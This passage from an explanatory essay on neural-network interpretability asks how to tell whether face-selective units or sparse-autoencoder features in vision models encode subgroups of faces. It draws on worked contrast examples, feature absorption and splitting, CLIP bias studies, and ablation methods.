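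Shi and colleagues included such pictures in their recordings from macaque face patches, where neurons switch to a face-specific code about 100 milliseconds after a face appears. Animal bodies without faces produced stronger average responses than some faces did, but only those faces triggered the switch. Some degraded pictures of faces also triggered the switch, although they produced rather weak responses.

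These neurons can respond weakly to a picture and still treat it as a face. Their response to a degraded face was weak, but the switch that followed was specific to faces. Shi and colleagues used this switch to score single pictures. It was robust for human and monkey faces, variable for dog faces and weaker for objects that look like faces.

The finding also bears on a dispute about whether face cells use a special code. On the general-purpose view, a face cell responds to the same visual features in every picture, but responds most to the values that faces have. Vinken and colleagues added evidence for this view in 2023 by finding face cells that responded reliably to objects, most of which had no face-like layout or recognisable face parts. The switch suggests that each view is right about part of the response. In The Transmitter's *switching neural code may solve ongoing face recognition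 debate*, the neuroscientist Grace Lindsay, who did not take part in the study, argues that researchers should give up strict definitions of tuning, in which a cell has one fixed response to certain stimuli.

Units in a standard image network have no such switch, so the general-purpose view fits them better than it fits the neurons. Such a unit may respond to a visual feature that varies between groups of faces.

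### Contrast between parts of the face

In most lighting, the eye region is darker than the nose and cheeks. A detector can use this pattern without any information about what eyes are. *The importance of contrast features in rat vision* describes a face-detection model by Sinha made up of twelve brightness comparisons between regions of the face. The model checks only which region is brighter, so changes in lighting hardly affect it.

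Face cells in macaques appear to use similar comparisons. *What Makes a Cell Face Selective?* (2012) reports recordings from monkeys looking at a face-like collage of flat patches whose brightness changed at random. Depending on the combination of brightnesses, half of the cells ranged from not responding at all to responding more strongly than they did to a real face. The responses depended mostly on the direction of the contrast, for example whether the nose was brighter or darker than the left eye, and the preferred directions were largely the same across cells. Most cells were also tuned to the geometry of the features.

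People depend on these contrasts too. *Adults' Awareness of Faces Follows Newborns' Looking Preferences* used a technique that temporarily keeps a picture out of awareness, and measured how long faces took to reach awareness. Turning faces upside down normally changes this time a lot. The effect was much smaller when light and dark were reversed, as in a photographic negative, and also smaller when the faces were lit from below.

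An artificial face unit may use different contrasts from the brain. Raman and Hosoya (2020), in *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle, face-processing*, repeated the collage experiment on a network that had learned to recognise people. The collage's 11 parts form 55 pairs. Most of the monkeys' neurons preferred contrasts involving the eyes or nose, but in every layer reported, most of the network's face-selective units preferred contrasts involving the forehead, the largest part of the collage.

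Hair around the forehead could easily produce a difference in activation between women and men. If a unit responds to the contrast between the forehead and the eyes, a dark fringe will lower its activation, and a receding hairline may raise it. If more of the women in the test pictures have fringes, the unit will seem selective for men. Covering the same area of the forehead in all the pictures would show whether it actually is.

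### How contrast can imitate a subclass

Whether contrast makes a unit respond less to dark skin depends on how the unit uses it. Suppose that the average pixel value of the eye region is 40 in two faces, and that the cheeks average 180 in a light-skinned face and 90 in a dark-skinned one. Let the unit's activation above the non-face baseline be proportional to one of these quantities:

| Quantity | Light-skinned face | Dark-skinned face | Retained response |
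|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the cheek is brighter, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Logarithm of cheek / eye region | 1.50 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| Cheek minus eye region | 140 | 50 | 0.36 |

The unit in the last row loses almost two thirds of its extra response for the dark-skinned face, although it encodes no subclass of faces. Its activation would fall smoothly across a series of faces with gradually darker skin. It would also fall for a light-skinned face in poor light. Halving the light reduces the pixel values to 20 and 90, and the difference between them from 140 to 70.

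The same can happen with age. If white eyebrows raise the average of an old man's eye region from 40 to 80, the difference falls to 100 and the retained response to 0.71. Reflections on reading glasses could have a similar effect.

The brightness and contrast controls in the stimulus plan may not be enough, because two pictures can match in overall contrast and still differ in the contrast between the eyes and the cheeks. A stricter control measures the contrasts between facial parts in each group of faces, then swaps those contrasts between the groups.

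If a unit uses the difference, multiplying all the pixel values of one face is enough to match it to the other. Multiplying the dark-skinned face by 2.8 gives 112 and 252, which raises its difference to 140, or multiplying the light-skinned face by 0.36 reduces its difference to 50. Multiplication doesn't change the ratio, so it won't match the faces for a unit that uses the logarithm of the ratio. Raising the pixel values of the light-skinned face to the power of 0.54 and rescaling them to the normal range would give it the same ratio as the dark-skinned one.

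If the reference group's mean is 10 and the non-face baseline is 1, the two explanations predict these activations for the unit that uses the difference:

| Picture | If the unit responds to contrast | If it responds to the group |
|---|---|---|
| Light-skinned face, original | 10 | 10 |
| Light-skinned face, contrast exchanged | 4.2 | 10 |
| Dark-skinned face, original | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Dark-skinned face, contrast exchanged | 10 | 4.2 |

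The original pictures alone can't distinguish between the explanations. Raters should also judge the altered pictures, because a large change in brightness may change the apparent ethnicity as well.

The collage avoids this difficulty because its eleven grey patches have no sex, age or ethnicity. A researcher can measure how the unit's activation depends on the contrasts in the collage, use that to predict the mean activation for each group of real faces, and compare the predictions with the observed means. If the predicted mean for dark-skinned faces is 4.2 and the observed mean is 4, contrast accounts for nearly all of the decline. If the observed mean is 1.5, something else also lowers the activation. The comparison works only for units that respond to the collage reasonably well.

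Even when activation declines because of contrast, the unit can be much worse at detecting one group. In the room with half the light, the dark-skinned face has a difference of 25 and a mean activation of 2.6. With a threshold of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, the unit would miss about 65% of dark-skinned faces, compared with 0.6% of light-skinned faces in the same room. A longer exposure would let the unit detect most of the missed faces, but it would not do this for a unit that responded only to white men.

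## From one unit to the whole network

A unit that responds only to men's faces doesn't encode the concept "face", but the network it belongs to may still detect every face. Other units may respond to the faces that this unit doesn't respond to, and a later layer may combine their outputs.

### Three narrow units and a broad one

Suppose one unit in a layer responds only to men's faces, another only to women's and another only to children's. A unit in the next layer outputs the largest of the three activations. The mean activations below are invented, and the activations of each of the first three units have a standard deviation of 1.

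| Images | Men's unit | Women's unit | Children's unit | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men's faces | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Women's faces | 1 | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Children's faces | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 |
| No face | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.85 |

With a threshold of 3, the men's unit misses about 98% of women's and children's faces. The unit in the next layer misses almost none, and it retains 0.88 of its response for women and 0.75 for children. It detects faces from all three groups, although none of its inputs does. An ordinary network can compute the maximum because max(*a*, *b*) = *a* + max(0, *b* − *a*), and many networks already replace negative values with 0.

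The combination does produce more false alarms. Each narrow unit exceeds 3 for about 2% of the images without faces, and at least one of the three does so for about 7%. Raising the threshold to 3.4 brings the rate back to 2% and still detects nearly all the children. But if none of the narrow units responds to very old women, the maximum won't either, whatever the threshold.

Researchers can easily overlook such narrow units. With equal numbers of men, women and children in the test set, each unit would have an AUC of only about 0.67 for faces against non-faces, so a rule that keeps units with an AUC above 0.95 would discard all three. In a test set with 1% children, the children's unit would hardly look face-selective, because its activation would average 1.07 for faces and 1 for everything else. To find such units, researchers have to apply the AUC rule to each group separately.

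Researchers call a code distributed when several units jointly carry information that no single unit carries. The weak gender signals that Parde and colleagues found across 512 units are another example.

### A general unit that the network uses selectively

The opposite can happen too. Suppose one unit averages 10 for every group's faces and 1 for non-faces, and another, which responds to short hair, averages 5 for men and 1 for women. If a later unit adds the two activations, subtracts 12 and replaces negative results with 0, it outputs 3 for men's faces and 0 for women's. It also outputs 0 for non-faces, even those that look like short hair, because 1 + 5 − 12 is negative.

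The general unit has a retained response of 1 for women, but a network that relies on the later unit fails to detect their faces. Testing the general unit alone would therefore make the network look much better than it is. Training could produce this pair of units if nearly all the faces in the training images had short hair.

### People and personal attributes in CLIP

In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) examined units in CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text. They focused on the last convolutional layer of its vision side. Some units responded to one famous person in photographs, drawings and pictures of the person's written name. Others responded to gender, age or facial features such as moustaches.

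CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with a combination of units, often units for related things, rather than a single unit for each person. For example, a unit for Donald Trump also fires, but more weakly, for Mike Pence and helps to represent him. Similarly, a unit's weak response to a group of faces may be part of how the network represents that group, so it isn't necessarily a failure.

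Ethnicity tended to appear in units that respond to regions of the world. Goh and colleagues labelled more than 400 images that activated an East Africa unit to different degrees, without seeing the activations. The strongest activations came mostly from flags, country names and similar national symbols, but the medium ones, which are much more common, seemed to be related mostly to ethnicity.

Models differed in which regions had their own unit. Every model examined had an Australia unit, but some had no unit for the United Kingdom and seemed to include it in a Europe unit. If face units vary in the same way, one copy of a network might have a separate unit for children's faces while another, trained on the same images, covers children with a general face unit. The general unit's retained response for children could then differ between the copies even if both detect children equally well.

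Region units also formed a rough hierarchy with gaps. The Europe unit fired for the names of European cities, but the United States unit mostly did not fire for the names of American cities. Narrower units, such as the West Coast unit, fired instead. Similarly, a general face unit might not fire for children's faces because a narrower unit responds to them.

### Feature splitting

Since 2021, many researchers have turned from a network's own units to the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder takes the list of activations **a** from one layer and computes a longer list of feature activations **f**, most of them 0, from which it reconstructs **a**:

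**f** = σ(**W**₁**a** + **b**₁)

**â** = **W**₂**f** + **b**₂

In the simplest version, σ replaces negative values with 0. Training adjusts the weights **W** and the constants **b** to make the reconstruction **â** close to **a** while keeping few features active, often by adding a penalty on the sum of the feature activations.

Feature splitting happens when a larger autoencoder replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats each feature as the set of inputs that activate it. The broad feature's set is then approximately the union of the narrow sets, which barely overlap. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe a language model in which one feature detects words that start with a capital L and another detects words that start with a lower-case l.

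A "face" feature could split in the same way into features for men's, women's and children's faces. Each would look like a subclass detector. The network's activations would not change, because researchers train the autoencoder on a finished network. A narrow feature may therefore reflect the size of the autoencoder. Repeating the test with a smaller autoencoder would help to check this.

Chanin and colleagues detect splitting with classifiers limited to *k* features. If going from one feature to two raises the F1 score by more than 0.03, their threshold, the concept has probably split. For faces, one could add features one at a time and check whether the miss rate for one group suddenly drops.

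### Feature absorption

With splitting, the narrow features together still clearly cover the concept. Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature remains but misses some cases. *Tree SAE* (2026) gives the example of a feature for female names. If another feature detects only "Lily", training may turn the general feature into one for female names except Lily.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Let **u** and **v** be perpendicular unit vectors that represent "face" and "child" in a layer. An adult's face produces **u** and a child's face produces **u** + **v**. The natural solution has a face feature and a child feature, both with an activation of 1 for a child's face, so the activations add up to 2.

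The autoencoder can reconstruct the activations just as well with a smaller penalty if its child feature stands for the combined direction (**u** + **v**)/√2. That feature alone then reconstructs a child's face with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, and the face feature can stay at 0. The encoder can achieve this by computing the face feature's activation as (**u** − **v**)·**a**, which gives 1 for an adult's face and 1 − 1 = 0 for a child's.

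Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers the training loss in a simple setting of this kind, and they show it in a simulation with four known features. One feature was present in 25% of the inputs and the other three in 5% each. When all four occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered them perfectly. When one of the rarer features occurred only alongside the common feature, the autoencoder's version of the common feature stopped firing on inputs that contained both. If the common feature were "face" and the rarer one "child", the face feature would miss children's faces, which would be a fifth of all faces.

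They then found the same pattern in a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. One feature seemed to detect words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", while a feature for that word did. To check whether the "short" feature had taken over the information about the first letter, they set that feature to 0, and the model became much less likely to spell the word correctly. Next they removed only the component of the feature that pointed in the "starts with S" direction. After that, setting the feature to 0 no longer had a significant effect, so this component had carried the information.

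Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser autoencoders. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of benchmarks for such autoencoders, illustrates absorption with a feature that activates on 95% of words starting with S but, for no apparent reason, not on the other 5%.

These experiments study spelling in language models, so they give no estimate of how often "face" features have such holes. The explanation should still apply to faces, because it requires only a sparsity penalty and one concept that includes another, as "face" includes "child's face". The silent United States unit in CLIP looks similar, but it is part of the network itself rather than a sparse autoencoder, and may have a different cause.

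Absorption is a serious confound when testing a "face" feature because it can make activation for one group fall sharply to the non-face baseline, which is the tuning-curve pattern that most strongly favours the subclass hypothesis. Before accepting that hypothesis, a researcher should check whether a second feature fires for the missed faces, and whether setting that second feature to 0 stops the network from detecting them.

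### Features in vision models

Whether one feature covers a whole concept may depend on how the network was trained. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a CLIP feature that activated for photographs of car accidents, crashed planes and cartoon crashes alike. In DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, features responded to visual aspects of accidents, such as crumpled metal, but no single feature covered all the styles. The paper suggests that CLIP learned from captions to group pictures that look different. In a network trained without captions, "face" might also be spread over several features, for example one for smooth round faces and another for wrinkled ones.

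Some researchers build autoencoders with an explicit hierarchy that places narrower features under a general one, but this doesn't always work. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) shows that in one such design, a general feature for living rooms and kitchens had narrower features with no clear connection to it.

Other features vary with personal attributes. An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP's activations for face photographs, without using gender, age or race labels. They then used FairFace's labels to look for features specific to a group. A feature qualified if it was active for at least 90% of the group's images and less than 90% of every other group's. This rule is quite loose, since a feature active for 91% of women and 89% of men would pass.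 For each group, they chose the qualifying feature with the highest mean activation on that group's images.

### Reading the whole layer

A linear classifier that uses all the units in a layer can show whether the layer distinguishes a group's faces from non-faces, even if no single unit does. It learns one weight per unit and adds up the weighted activations. In the example with three narrow units, with equal weights, the sum averages 10 for children's faces and 3 for non-faces, with a standard deviation of about 1.7 for each. A threshold that misclassifies 2% of the non-faces as faces would miss only about 2% of the children's faces.

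A classifier trained only on men's faces and non-faces would learn to rely on the men's unit alone, and would miss nearly all women and children. So it is worth training a second classifier on a balanced set of faces and testing both on new people from every group. If both detect girls' faces, the layer represents men's and girls' faces in a similar way. If only the second does, the layer still carries information about girls' faces, but in different units.

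As with Harding's probes, success shows only that the layer contains the information. Finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

### Removing and amplifying a unit

The most direct intervention is to remove the unit by fixing its activation at a constant value, so that it no longer depends on the picture. We then measure how many faces from each group the network still detects. If we fix the men's unit at 1, the unit in the next layer detects only about 5% of men's faces, but it still detects women and children almost as well as before.

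The choice of constant affects the result. The unit may never normally output zero, so many researchers use its mean over a set of images instead. But if a quarter of those images show men's faces, the mean of the men's unit is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 1 = 3.25. That exceeds the threshold of 3, so the network would classify every picture as containing a face. Using the mean over images without faces avoids this.

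Amplification is the opposite intervention. If the network detects a face in a picture of a lamp when the men's unit is raised to 10, the unit's signal is enough to trigger face detection. A captioning network could give a more informative result, because its caption might include "a man" rather than "a face". *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) reports that changing the activation of certain units could remove concepts from a model's image captions. The new value should stay within the unit's usual range, since an extreme one can disrupt the network in ways that have little to do with how it normally works.

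For a unit that responds strongly to adults' faces and weakly to children's, the results would support different conclusions:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Removing the unit lowers detection of adults but not of children | Other units are enough to detect children |
| Removing the unit lowers detection of both | The network uses even the weak response to children |
| The network misses children, but a whole-layer classifier detects them | The layer contains the information, but later layers don't use it for this task |
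| The network and the classifier both miss children | The layer lacks the information, or holds it in a form that a linear classifier can't read |
| Removing the unit changes nothing | The task doesn't depend on the unit, or other units duplicate it |

### Interventions in CLIP

Recent interventions in CLIP concern occupations, hair colour and image searches rather than face detection, but they show how much the method can reveal. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, which combine information from different parts of an image, using 25,416 photographs of people in 42 occupations. CLIP labelled 78.2% of the female doctors and 39.4% of the male doctors as nurses.

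Yasser and colleagues identified four of CLIP's 384 heads as likely carriers of gender information and fixed their outputs at the mean. The share of female doctors that CLIP labelled correctly rose from 13.4% to 29.6%, and most of the gain came from a single head. Across occupations, a measure of how strongly the predictions depended on gender fell from 0.381 to 0.362. Removing four random heads from the same layers left it at 0.381 on average over ten repetitions, so the drop probably depended on which heads were removed. But accuracy for nurses fell by 5.4 percentage points, so the intervention moved some of the errors from doctors to nurses.

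Removing three heads linked to age had almost no effect on how strongly predictions depended on age. Yasser and colleagues suggest that age information is spread more widely through the model, but they acknowledge that their method may have missed the right heads.

An and colleagues found something close to the opposite. They had CLIP retrieve face photographs for neutral descriptions and measured how uneven the mix of people was, with lower scores meaning a more even mix. Setting the age features to 0 gave an age score of 72.7, while setting random features to 0 gave 90.1. For race, the scores were 43.5 and 57.6. For gender, they were 10.5 and 10.6, so removing the gender features had practically the same effect as removing random ones.

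The studies may disagree because they used different versions of CLIP, different tasks and different components. How concentrated an attribute looks in the network depends partly on which components a researcher removes.

The gender result also shows why random controls are necessary. The unaltered model scored roughly 20, so without the control, the fall to 10.5 would have looked like a large effect of the gender features. Most of the fall must have come from replacing CLIP's output with the autoencoder's reconstruction. At that full strength, the replacement also reduced accuracy on an easy object recognition task from 99.5% to 59.1%. A researcher testing face detection should therefore also check whether the altered network can still recognise other objects, such as chairs.

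Setting features to 0 may also leave much of the information in place. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried to remove gender from CLIP's image embeddings, the lists of numbers it produces for pictures. They compared setting selected features to 0 with removing one direction from the whole embedding. On photographs of celebrities, a measure of gender imbalance in search results fell from 0.114 to 0.061 when they set features to 0, and to 0.035 when they removed the direction. Setting features to 0 also did more damage to hair-colour recognition. For the worst-affected combination of gender and hair colour, it lowered the AUC from 0.755 to 0.528, close to chance, while removing the direction lowered it to 0.629.

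### What redundancy hides

If two units respond identically to men's faces and the next layer takes the maximum, removing either one changes nothing. A researcher who removes units one at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the network can't detect men without at least one of them. Testing every pair quickly becomes impractical. A layer with 250 face-selective units, about as many as Baek and colleagues found in untrained networks, has 31,125 pairs.

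Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, deal with this by estimating each unit's effect on the output and then testing a whole set of the most influential units. They use two scores, which we can adapt to faces. Let *d*(*K*) be the share of a group's faces that the network detects when only the units in the set *K* work normally and all the others stay at their means:

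Faithfulness of *S* = (*d*(*S*) − *d*(none)) / (*d*(all) − *d*(none))

Completeness of *S* = (*d*(all except *S*) − *d*(none)) / (*d*(all) − *d*(none))

Ideally, faithfulness is 1, meaning the set is enough for the task, and completeness is 0, meaning nothing outside the set can do it. A lower completeness score therefore means a more complete set. In a language model with 8 billion parameters, Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 units to get close to both values on a test of subject-verb agreement.

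If two men's units are identical, either one alone has a faithfulness of 1 for men's faces, but its completeness is also 1, which shows that it has a duplicate. The pair together has the ideal scores of 1 and 0. For women's faces, the same pair has a faithfulness of 0 and a completeness of 1, because the network relies entirely on other units. Calculating both scores for each group would show which units the network relies on for that group's faces.

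Redundancy may also differ between groups. If skewed training data gave a network two units for men's faces and only one for women's, removing any single unit would not affect detection of men but might badly reduce detection of women. Suppose one of the men's units is also the only unit that responds to women. Removing it would lower detection of women alone, so it would seem to serve only women even though it responds just as strongly to men. Removing both men's units together would reveal its role in detecting men, because detection of men would then fall too.
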